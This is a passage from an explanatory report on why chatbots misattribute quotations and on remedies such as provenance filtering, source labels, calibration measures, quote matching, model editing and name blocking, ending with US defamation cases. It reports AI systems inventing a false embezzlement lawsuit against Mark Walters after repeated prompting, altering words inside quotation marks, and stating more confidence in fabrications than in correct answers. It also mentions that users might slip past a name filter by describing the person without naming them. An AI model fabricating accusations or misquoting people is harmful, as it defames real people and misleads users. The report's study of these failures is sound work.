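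Repetition also helps models learn true attributions, so removing every duplicate would do some harm. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, a model's minimum error rate rises with the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Cutting each real quotation to a single copy could therefore replace some misattributions learned from the data with ones the model invents.

### Checking attributions against a record

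A more direct remedy is provenance filtering, choosing training text by its source and by whether its attributions can be traced to a primary record. For quotations, this would take three steps.

1. A program finds every passage that credits words or a view to a named person.
2. It looks for a primary record, such as a recording, a transcript, a letter or the person's own book.
3. It keeps the passage if the record supports it. If the record contradicts the passage or there is no record, it relabels the passage or drops it.

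The program would have to distinguish articles that dispute an attribution from those that assert it, or it would delete Quote Investigator's entries along with the errors they correct. For quotations with no known record, such as the Rockefeller line, "unverified" would be a fairer label than "false".

Relabelling preserves more text than dropping. *Institutional Books* (2026) takes this approach to duplicate paragraphs in scanned books, mostly marking them and leaving them in place so that later users can decide what to do with them. A mark at the top of a page may not be enough for false quotations, though, since Slocum and colleagues found that models still treated plausible claims as true when the documents containing them opened with a warning. Rewriting the sentence itself would probably be safer, for example as "a line often credited to Einstein, though nobody has found it in his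 writings".

The first step is feasible. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* cites DirectQuote, a dataset for finding quotations in news articles and matching them to speakers, which could help train the program. Running the program over a whole corpus would take a lot of computing, but far less than training a large model. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that a model-based quality classifier needs about 6,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to process 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 corpus would take about 2,400 hours.

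Matching quotations to speakers is harder than scoring pages and might need a larger model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each document, which took about 1,500 chip-hours. If those documents contained the 160 billion tokens they used for training, doing the same for the Olmo 3 corpus would take about 56,000 chip-hours. By comparison, at the training speed given in *Olmo 3*, the main training stage of its 32-billion-parameter model would have taken about 780,000 chip-hours.

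Finding the records is the difficult part. The program would need only one search per quotation, however many pages repeat it, but some searches take experts years, as with the line about facing a crisis. Many letters, interviews and local speeches have never been digitised, and others are behind paywalls.

The filter would therefore work best for people whose words are well documented. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 quotations from a senator, 950 of them real, and the program can find records for 95 percent of the real ones. Dropping everything unverified would remove all 50 false quotations and about 48 real ones. Now suppose the corpus has 20 quotations from a local councillor, 19 of them real, and records exist for only a fifth of those. The same rule would remove the one false quotation and about 15 real ones. The model would be left with about four quotations from the councillor and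 might be more likely to guess.

Judging whole websites takes less work than judging each quotation. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) offer an open dataset of credibility scores for websites, which they describe as "one signal among many". Such scores could help remove sites that routinely invent experts, but they would be little use against the Wilde line on Penguin's site or the Einstein essay at Scientific American.

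Companies and research groups have published accounts of filtering web text for quality, language and repetition, but none appears to have reported checking attributions against primary records.

### Telling the model where text came from

Developers who can't verify every quotation could still label each document with its source. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple account of why this might help. Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

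*p*(next word | text) = Σ *p*(next word | text, source) × *p*(source | text).

Suppose 90 percent of the pages that credit the insanity line to someone are on inspirational sites and 10 percent are on careful reference sites. Einstein gets the credit on 98 percent of the inspirational pages and 18 percent of the careful ones. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of page assigns him a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 pages. If the model had learned to use source labels, it would assign him a probability of 0.18 when the label showed a careful site.

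Gao and colleagues tested source labels on ordinary web text. For the first 90 percent of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the names out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests. A model trained without the names scored 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

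The score on TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. That is weak evidence about misquotations, because few of the test's questions concern them. The researchers trained each model once, and giving the ordinary model more text raised its score to 37.8 percent without any labels.

Replacing the domain names with random strings worked just as well on average. The model seems to have benefited from knowing which pages belonged together, not from what the names meant. Labels could still change its answers after training. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model got 60.9 percent right, compared with 53.6 percent when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

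Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. Their version, which used full web addresses, improved the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 percent when the prompt included five worked examples, but made almost no difference when it included none. Labels showing a page's quality score didn't help. That is discouraging for a "verified" label, which resembles a quality score more than an address. However, all the text came from FineWeb-Edu, which excludes low-scoring pages, so the labeled pages differed little in quality.

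The length of the prompt may explain some of these differences. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Some models were trained with labels identifying the grammar on half their examples, and others were trained without labels. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without a label, and measured how often it completed the string correctly.

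| Length of the start (tokens) | Trained without labels (%) | Trained with full labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 0 |
| 10 | 83 | 74 |
| 25 | 82 | 83 |
| 50 | 83 | 82 |

The models trained with labels were worse at working out the grammar from a short prompt. Real language is much less rigid, so a failure this complete is unlikely in a chatbot. But "Who said this?" gives few clues about which kind of source to rely on, and labels might help least with short questions like it.

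In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied a problem closer to misattribution, in which the training text supports two different answers. They trained models on news articles with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and gave the country in a label. They measured how often a model shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0 to 7.8 percent for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent for models with 3 billion. The gains are small, and each answer was correct for some country, whereas with a misquotation the model has to learn that one source is wrong.

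Developers already use source labels for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text, to make training more efficient.

### Training a model to cite what it learned

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to repeat the label. The researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents, each labeled with its own identifier, that contained facts about fictional people. They then used half the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of the document containing the answer, and tested it on the other half.

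Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. The model also answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 80.9 percent for a model trained without identifiers. But the repetition added about 80 percent more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A single identifier at the end did work if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it, though this made answers longer.

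Each fact appeared in only one original document, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources. A model that had learned the insanity line from thousands of pages might accurately cite an inspirational essay as its source and still be wrong about whether Einstein said it, though the user would at least have a page to check.

These experiments were not designed to correct misattributed quotations. To adapt them, developers would have to label each quotation separately, because one page can contain both real and false ones. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest putting the label right beside the quotation. The label would also have to record whether anyone had found a primary source, which a web address doesn't show. Training with these labels would have to improve answers to short questions that contain no label, unless the chatbot added one to every question. The model would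 also need enough examples to learn that "unverified" is a reason to doubt the name that follows.

### A test with matched models

Researchers could test the remedy without checking an entire corpus. They would choose 300 misquotations with well-documented histories, split them randomly into two halves, and use a search tool to find every page in an open corpus that repeats them. They would correct the first half's attributions in one copy of the corpus and the second half's in another, then train one model from scratch on each copy, keeping everything else identical.

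Researchers would train one model on text that gives each misquotation its false attribution, and another on text that gives it a verified one. They would ask both models who said each line, in many wordings and without web search, and compare the probabilities the models gave to the false name. They would also ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether Einstein said a particular line.

If the models learned these errors from the web, they should be much less likely to give the false name for quotations the researchers had corrected in the training data. A model that still named Einstein for a line that no page in its corpus credited to him would be inventing the attribution. If models named the false speaker 60 percent of the time without the correction, 300 misquotations would be enough to reliably detect a drop of about 11 percentage points.

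The models would have to be large enough to learn the quotations. Training each one on 500 billion tokens would take about 18,000 chip-hours at the speed that *Olmo 3* reports for its 7-billion-parameter model. A well-funded research group could provide that much computing time.

The researchers could train a third model to measure the harm from stricter filtering. They would remove from its training text every attribution they couldn't verify, including those outside the 300, and test it on real quotations from people with few primary records. If it named the wrong person more often than the other two models did, the filter would be protecting famous people like Einstein but making the model less accurate about people like local councillors.

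## Remedies in the model and in its answers

Developers can't retrain a large model from scratch each time somebody documents another misquotation. They can instead use measures of the model's uncertainty about who said something, check its quotations before users see them, edit its weights, or block some names. Uncertainty measures help most when the model is guessing. Checking quotations is easiest when the chatbot has searched the web, because there is a page to check them against.

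### How sure a model is about a speaker

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a model names 100 speakers with 80 percent confidence in each, about 80 of the names should be right. A chatbot could then name a speaker only when its confidence was above a set threshold, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and otherwise decline to answer.

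The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, calculate it by sorting a model's answers into bins according to their stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) × |*accₘ* − *confₘ*|

*N* is the total number of answers, and *nₘ* is the number in bin *m*. *accₘ* is the share of correct answers in that bin, and *confₘ* is their average stated confidence across all answers in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

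Suppose a model answers ten questions, six about general facts and four about who said something. It assigns 90 percent confidence to five answers and 60 percent to the other five.

| Stated confidence | All ten answers | General facts | "Who said this?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 right | 3 of 3 right | 1 of 2 right |
| 60% | 3 of 5 right | 3 of 3 right | 0 of 2 right |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

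For all ten answers, the error is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, which looks good. For the four attributions, it is 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0 − 0.6| = 0.50, which is very poor. The model's confidence is too high for speakers and too low for general facts, and these errors almost cancel out when both kinds of answer are in the same bin.

A good overall score can also hide poor calibration on attributions because the test contains few of them. If 20 of 1,000 questions ask who said something, and the model's confidence on those is 50 percentage points too high, those questions add at most 0.01 to its overall calibration error.

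Real models are also too confident on some tasks and not confident enough on others. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate. They tended to be overconfident when solving logic puzzles and judging whether an answer was invented, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

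The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. When they predicted a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 percent and their true chance of being right was 9.6 percent. When they predicted it to within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 percent and their true chance was 92.0 percent. Obscure quotations are hard, since even the best models on AttriBench named the right author only about a quarter of the time. We therefore expect models to be overconfident about such quotations, although Michael and colleagues didn't test them.

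*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a calibration score for each task alongside the usual measure of performance, and says few researchers do this because of convention, not difficulty. Identifying who made a statement would need its own score, and probably separate scores for famous and obscure speakers. AttriBench could supply many of the questions, but its published results measure the models' accuracy, not their confidence.

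### Whether the confidence is informative

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model named the right author for 27 percent of quotations and was 27 percent sure of every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong names. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

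Published results range from excellent to worse than chance. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues report scores of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models scored only 0.28 to 0.36 because they were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers.

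*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how well six leading models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. This is more like guessing who said an unfamiliar line than answering trivia is. In five of the models, stated confidence either had no useful relation to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. The trivia test was much easier, with more than 90 percent of answers right and only 17 errors between the two models.

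A model's stated confidence also depends on how the developer asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed a threshold of 80 percent. A chatbot that used such a threshold to decide whether to name a speaker would sometimes decide differently based only on the wording of the question.

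Attaching a confidence to every sentence does not solve the problem either. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The model's average confidence was 92 percent for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 percent for the five that it contradicted. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but few readers would take 83 percent as a warning.

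### Verified speakers, not popular ones

Researchers must compare a model's confidence with verified attributions, not with web text. In the example of 1,000 pages about the insanity line, a model that gives Einstein a 90 percent probability would look perfectly calibrated if a randomly chosen page served as the answer key. According to Quote Investigator's findings, Einstein is never the right answer, so the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 90 percentage points.

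*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also suggests tracing answers to the training examples that influenced them, to show whether a confident answer has support in the data. For a popular misquotation, such as one wrongly credited to Einstein, the traced examples would mislead the user because they would include many pages that repeat the error.

Even ordinary mistakes in an answer key can distort the results. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that the trivia key marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors were correct answers, as were three of Claude Sonnet 5's 12. Each model also had one apparent error on the same disputed question. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. When the key marks a correct answer wrong, the model looks overconfident. A misquotation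 in the key would instead make a confident error look like knowledge.

A good test would also include wrong names that are more famous than the right one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Accuracy fell from 45 percent when the models chose the least famous answers to 3 percent when they chose the most famous, but their average confidence stayed between 54 and 59 percent.

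Much of that drop comes from the design of the test. Most of the right answers were obscure and many of the wrong ones were famous, so a model that chose a very famous option was almost certainly wrong. A fairer comparison uses the same questions with different wrong options. Llama 3 8B got 44.9 percent right with random wrong options and 45.5 percent with the most famous ones, so fame made no real difference to it. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1 to 58.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4 percent.

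There is also evidence that models don't choose a wrong name just because it is famous. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between pairs of scientists, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. One version of GPT was wrong 8.2 percent of the time in those cases and 13.5 percent of the time in the others. The researchers think the models link particular people with particular institutions, awards or fields. If the same is true of quotations, models would be more likely to credit a joke about politicians to Mark Twain than to Einstein, though both are famous.

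A chatbot must also be able to say that nobody knows, as with the Rockefeller line. When Abdallah and colleagues made "None of the above" the right answer, the models chose it only 11 percent of the time and the most famous name 34 percent of the time.

### Asking the same question again

A model can also show doubt by giving different answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a measure. They ask a question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, they then calculate

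*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers credit a line to Twain five times, Oscar Wilde three times and George Bernard Shaw twice, *H* is 1.03. If all ten name Twain, it is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, this measure detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the probability the model gave that its own answer was true.

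Farquhar and colleagues also tried it on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers was a better sign of error than GPT-4's own judgement of whether the claim was likely to be true. The method should help with moderately well-known people, whose familiar names may prompt a model to guess.

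The measure can't detect a false attribution that a model has learned firmly, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

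On science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.46. It could hardly have done much better on the self-consistent errors, because an error that never varies has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can score lower. If the model always attributed the insanity line to Einstein, that answer would look as safe as attributing *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen.

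Meyer and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, and Claude repeated two of its eight. In one of these repeated errors, the model named the wrong boxer.

A second model can help detect a model's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also added information from a second model's internal activity to a classifier that read the first model's internal activity. This raised the classifier's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent science errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

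The small overlap suggests that few of these errors were popular misconceptions that both models had learned from the web, but it may also reflect the Llama model's much larger size, which made it less likely to make any given error. Tan and colleagues do not determine the cause. A second model would probably help least with famous misquotations, because both models are likely to have learned them.

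### Asking about neighbouring facts

A model that gives the right answer every time can also abandon it under slight pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested one Qwen model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

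Xu and colleagues suggest testing whether the model also knows related facts. Their score is

*S* = *p*(target) × (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₘ*)^(1/*m*),

where *p*(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and the other terms are how often it answers each of *m* neighbouring questions correctly. Suppose that a model always credits "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to George Santayana. It answers three related questions, such as which book the line comes from, correctly 90, 80 and 30 percent of the time. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.6.

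The researchers built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring facts, and tested four models on facts they had always answered correctly. When other agents in the prompt pushed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent for the third of facts with the highest scores and by 23 to 29 percent for the third with the lowest. The gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

This is good evidence that a model holds a fact more firmly when it knows the surrounding facts. The score is less useful for finding misquotations because it counts correct answers, which somebody has to know already. The researchers also didn't test whether errors a model had learned firmly would score low.

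The idea could still be adapted by asking a model several times where a person said a quotation. A real quotation has a date and an occasion, but a model that credits Einstein with the insanity line might name a different letter or lecture each time. Those varying answers would be a warning sign even if the model named Einstein every time. But many real quotations also circulate without a source, so the check would wrongly flag some of them. It would also miss a false quotation with a consistent story behind it, like the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted with thousands of supporting documents.

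### Checking the words in quotation marks

Readers take quotation marks to mean exact words, and a program can check these without relying on the model's confidence. Before a chatbot shows its answer, the program would look for each quoted passage in the page the chatbot fetched. If it found no exact match, it would remove the quotation marks or replace the passage with text copied from the page.

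A program that matches quotations against the text of the source article would have caught Perplexity's change of "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks. To catch ChatGPT crediting Volodymyr Zelensky with his minister's words, which were in the article, the program would also have to check that the article attributed them to the same speaker. That is harder than matching text.

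Matching has to ignore some differences, such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks, but ignoring too many lets errors through. A program that ignored apostrophes would accept "clear your mind of can't" as Samuel Johnson's "clear your mind of cant". Translated quotations have no exact match in the original, so the chatbot would need to label them as translations or show the original words.

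Some systems keep the model from writing the quotation. Willison describes a design by Matt Yeung called deterministic quoting, in which software copies quotations directly from the source documents so that the model can't alter them. Anthropic offers developers a related feature that splits the documents they supply into sentences and passes these to Claude with the user's question. Claude's answer cites the sentences it relied on. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software extracts the cited text, which guarantees that every citation points to a real passage in the documents.

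That guarantee covers only the citation. Claude still writes the sentence the citation is supposed to support, and could attach a real passage to a sentence that names the wrong speaker. A user who opened the citation would at least see the original words.

When a chatbot answers from stored knowledge, there is no fetched page to check its answer against. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce more text word for word from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training. They had a model write several answers to each of up to 20,000 questions and scored each answer by the share of its overlapping 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia. They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

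The average score of Llama 2 7B's chat version rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent, and from 26.8 to 41.4 percent on questions from a different source. The share of its TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 46.6 to 51.5 percent, although the researchers hadn't trained it for truthfulness. Its scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

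Zhang and colleagues use "quote" for any text that matches Wikipedia, whether or not a person said it. The score doesn't reward naming the right speaker. A 25-character string is only about five words, so a model could join a real phrase to the wrong name and still score well, because each piece would match some text in Wikipedia. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. A better score for quotations would reward only complete matches that include the speaker's name, and would use a collection of verified quotations instead of Wikipedia.

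No kind of matching can correct a source that is wrong. Penguin's website attributes the "Be yourself" line to Oscar Wilde, so the line would pass an exact check. The false Pierre Poilievre quotation would also have passed before The New York Times corrected it. Matching also can't detect a real quotation that misleads because the sentence before it is missing. To catch these errors, the program would need the same primary records that provenance filtering needs.

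### Editing what a model has stored

Developers can also try to correct the error in the model's weights. Model editing aims to change one stored fact without changing anything else. Most tests of it use simple facts, such as where a landmark is. A stored claim about a politician's views on taxes is harder to change, because the model may also have stored the speeches and votes that support it.

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* with a benchmark called FOE. They took the recorded positions of American public figures from OnTheIssues, a website that classifies such positions from speeches, votes and policy decisions. They kept only those that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could already recall correctly. This left 2,178 positions held by 261 people on 19 types of issue. For each position,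 they tried to make the model assert the opposite.

The eight methods tested work in three ways. ROME rewrites weights in a single layer, where the fact seems to be stored. FT-M, LoRA, AdaLoRA and DPO train the model further. ActAdd, CAA and BiPO change the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights.

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the edited model's answers from 0 to 2. An answer scored 0 if it didn't state the new view. It scored 1 if it stated the new view with no evidence, with poorly sourced evidence or with evidence against it, and 2 if it backed the new view with consistent evidence, whether or not that evidence was true. The researchers checked samples of the scores for ROME and FT-M by hand and agreed with every one.

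The table gives the average scores for Llama 3.1. In the last two columns, the model scores 2 for stating the real, unedited view with consistent evidence, so a high score means the edit did little damage.

| Method | New view, asked directly | New view, when challenged | Same person's other views | Other people's views on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
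| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.09 |

The most successful methods scored about 1, meaning they usually changed the stated view without changing the evidence to match. After a ROME edit, Mistral generated an answer that attributed to Kamala Harris support for an absolute right to gun ownership, then described this as misleading and cited a bill to ban assault weapons, listing her as a co-author. Llama's answer after the same edit contained the new view but no evidence.

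The edits were weaker still when the question made the model analyse the evidence before choosing an answer. In Llama, FT-M, LoRA and AdaLoRA then produced the new view with matching evidence less than 10 percent of the time, while ROME did so 33 percent of the time.

The damage to other knowledge was severe. After a ROME edit to one of a politician's views, Llama's average score on that politician's other views fell from 1.73 to 0.08. Further training with LoRA or AdaLoRA left it almost unable to state anybody's real view on the same issue. Methods that did less damage were also less effective at changing the intended view.

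Cao and colleagues replaced true views with false ones, while a developer repairing a misattribution would do the reverse, so any conclusion about repairs drawn from their results is an inference. Correcting an error could be easier, because the true view should fit the other facts stored in the model. If a model's answers wrongly described Harris as opposing gun control, but the model had also stored information about such a bill, the correction would be consistent with that information. But if the model had learned the error from many web pages, it might also have learned false evidence for it, which could still appear in its answers after the correction.

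The damage to other views seems likely whether the new view is true or false, because the methods work the same way in both cases. A developer who corrected one view wrongly credited to a senator could therefore introduce errors about several of the senator's other views. The tests used small models, made one edit at a time and didn't include quotations, so the scores may differ for current chatbots. According to the paper, changing several of a person's views at once would probably be harder still.

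Teaching a correction together with its context may work better than changing an isolated fact. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong and trained it to give the right answer whether the prompt contained related information, irrelevant information or neither. The model then answered 93 percent of the questions correctly. With misleading context in the prompt, its average accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 33 percent for the better of two ordinary training methods. The researchers warn that the same training could make a model keep repeating false information when somebody tries to correct it. This would be a particular risk with politicians' views, because they change.

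### Blocking a name

The crudest remedy is to stop a chatbot from producing a person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again.

Users found several other blocked names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. ChatGPT had made false accusations against Turley and Hood, and Hood had threatened to sue. OpenAI didn't publish a list of blocked names or its reasons for each one. The block seems to have been a filter on ChatGPT's output rather than a change to the model's weights, because OpenAI's models could still produce the names through its service for developers.

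A filter like this prevents the chatbot from repeating an accusation next to the person's name, whether the model learned it, invented it or found it on the web. But it also blocks true statements, so ChatGPT couldn't credit Zittrain with his own books or tell a user that an accusation against Turley was false. A user might also get around the filter by referring to the person by job or best-known work instead of by name, since the false claim could still be in the weights.

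Blocking a name also harms other people who share it. A filter that matches only the letters can't distinguish the mayor from any other Brian Hood. ChatGPT would stop partway through writing a class list that included a pupil with that name, and a job applicant with the name couldn't get help with a CV that included it. The more common the name, the more people the block affects.

A narrower filter could look for the false claim instead of the name. A second model would compare each draft answer with a list of claims the company knew to be false, and block the answer only if it repeated a claim about the person it was known to be false about. People with the same name could then use the chatbot normally, and it could still discuss that person's real work. The filter would catch only errors that somebody had already reported, and the second model would sometimes have to determine which Brian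 Hood an answer was about.

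## Defamation claims in the United States

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. A person may sue a company that knows its chatbot is spreading a false claim about them and does not stop it. Few people in the United States have sued over a language model's output, and courts have ruled on whether the claim is legally valid in only three of the six main cases.

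### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation rules differ between states, but *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarizes what they have in common. The claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed their reputation. One reader is enough, so a chatbot's private reply to a single user can count. Some states presume harm if the statement accuses a person of something as serious as a crime, while others, including Tennessee, require evidence of harm.

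The required degree of fault depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to avoid the error. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice doesn't require spite. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. People who are prominent only in a particular controversy are "limited-purpose" public figures, and have to prove actual malice only for statements connected with that controversy.

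These rules assume that a person decided to publish the statement. When the defendant is a company, a public figure must show that the individuals responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. But usually nobody at an AI company sees a chatbot's answer before the user does.

The law professor Eugene Volokh describes two ways a defamation claim against an AI company might succeed, according to Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*. The claimant could tell the company about the false statement and show that its software kept producing it. Or a private person could show that the company was negligent and that the error caused a real loss, such as lost business.

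### Warnings and notice

OpenAI's first defence was that ChatGPT's answers are "probabilistic" and so can never be statements of fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI also called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for the text. OpenAI asked a Georgia court to dismiss the case on these grounds, but the court refused in January 2024 without explaining why.

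Companies have since defended themselves mainly by pointing to their warnings to users. In January 2026, Google told a federal court that because of the disclaimers on its AI Overviews, ordinary users would not believe the overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Companies also argue that nobody believed the statement, that the user provoked it with leading prompts, or that no employee knew it was false.

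Claimants reply that the company's own software wrote the words, and they treat the warnings as an admission. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". He argued that a company that constantly tells users its product makes things up must know it is circulating falsehoods.

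A general warning is weak evidence for both sides. It shows that the company expected some answers to be false, but not that anybody knew the disputed answer was false. It also doesn't tell readers which answers to disbelieve. A complaint about a specific statement is much better evidence of what the company knew, at least if the software repeats the statement after the complaint.

### Walters v. OpenAI

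In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a pro-gun website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the excerpts Riehl pasted in, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Riehl then gave it a link to the full complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but after more requests it described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzlement.

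ChatGPT described Walters as the foundation's former treasurer and chief financial officer and generated the full text of a legal complaint against him. Walters had never held either post, and the lawsuit did not exist.

The model almost certainly invented the accusation. No one has found an earlier source for it, and the real lawsuit was too recent to be in the model's training data. Walters was a well-known broadcaster on gun rights, so his name was plausible in a lawsuit about a gun-rights group. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of models that guess instead of declining to answer.

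In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT gave "flat-out fictional responses". He also had the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he confirmed that the accusation was false.

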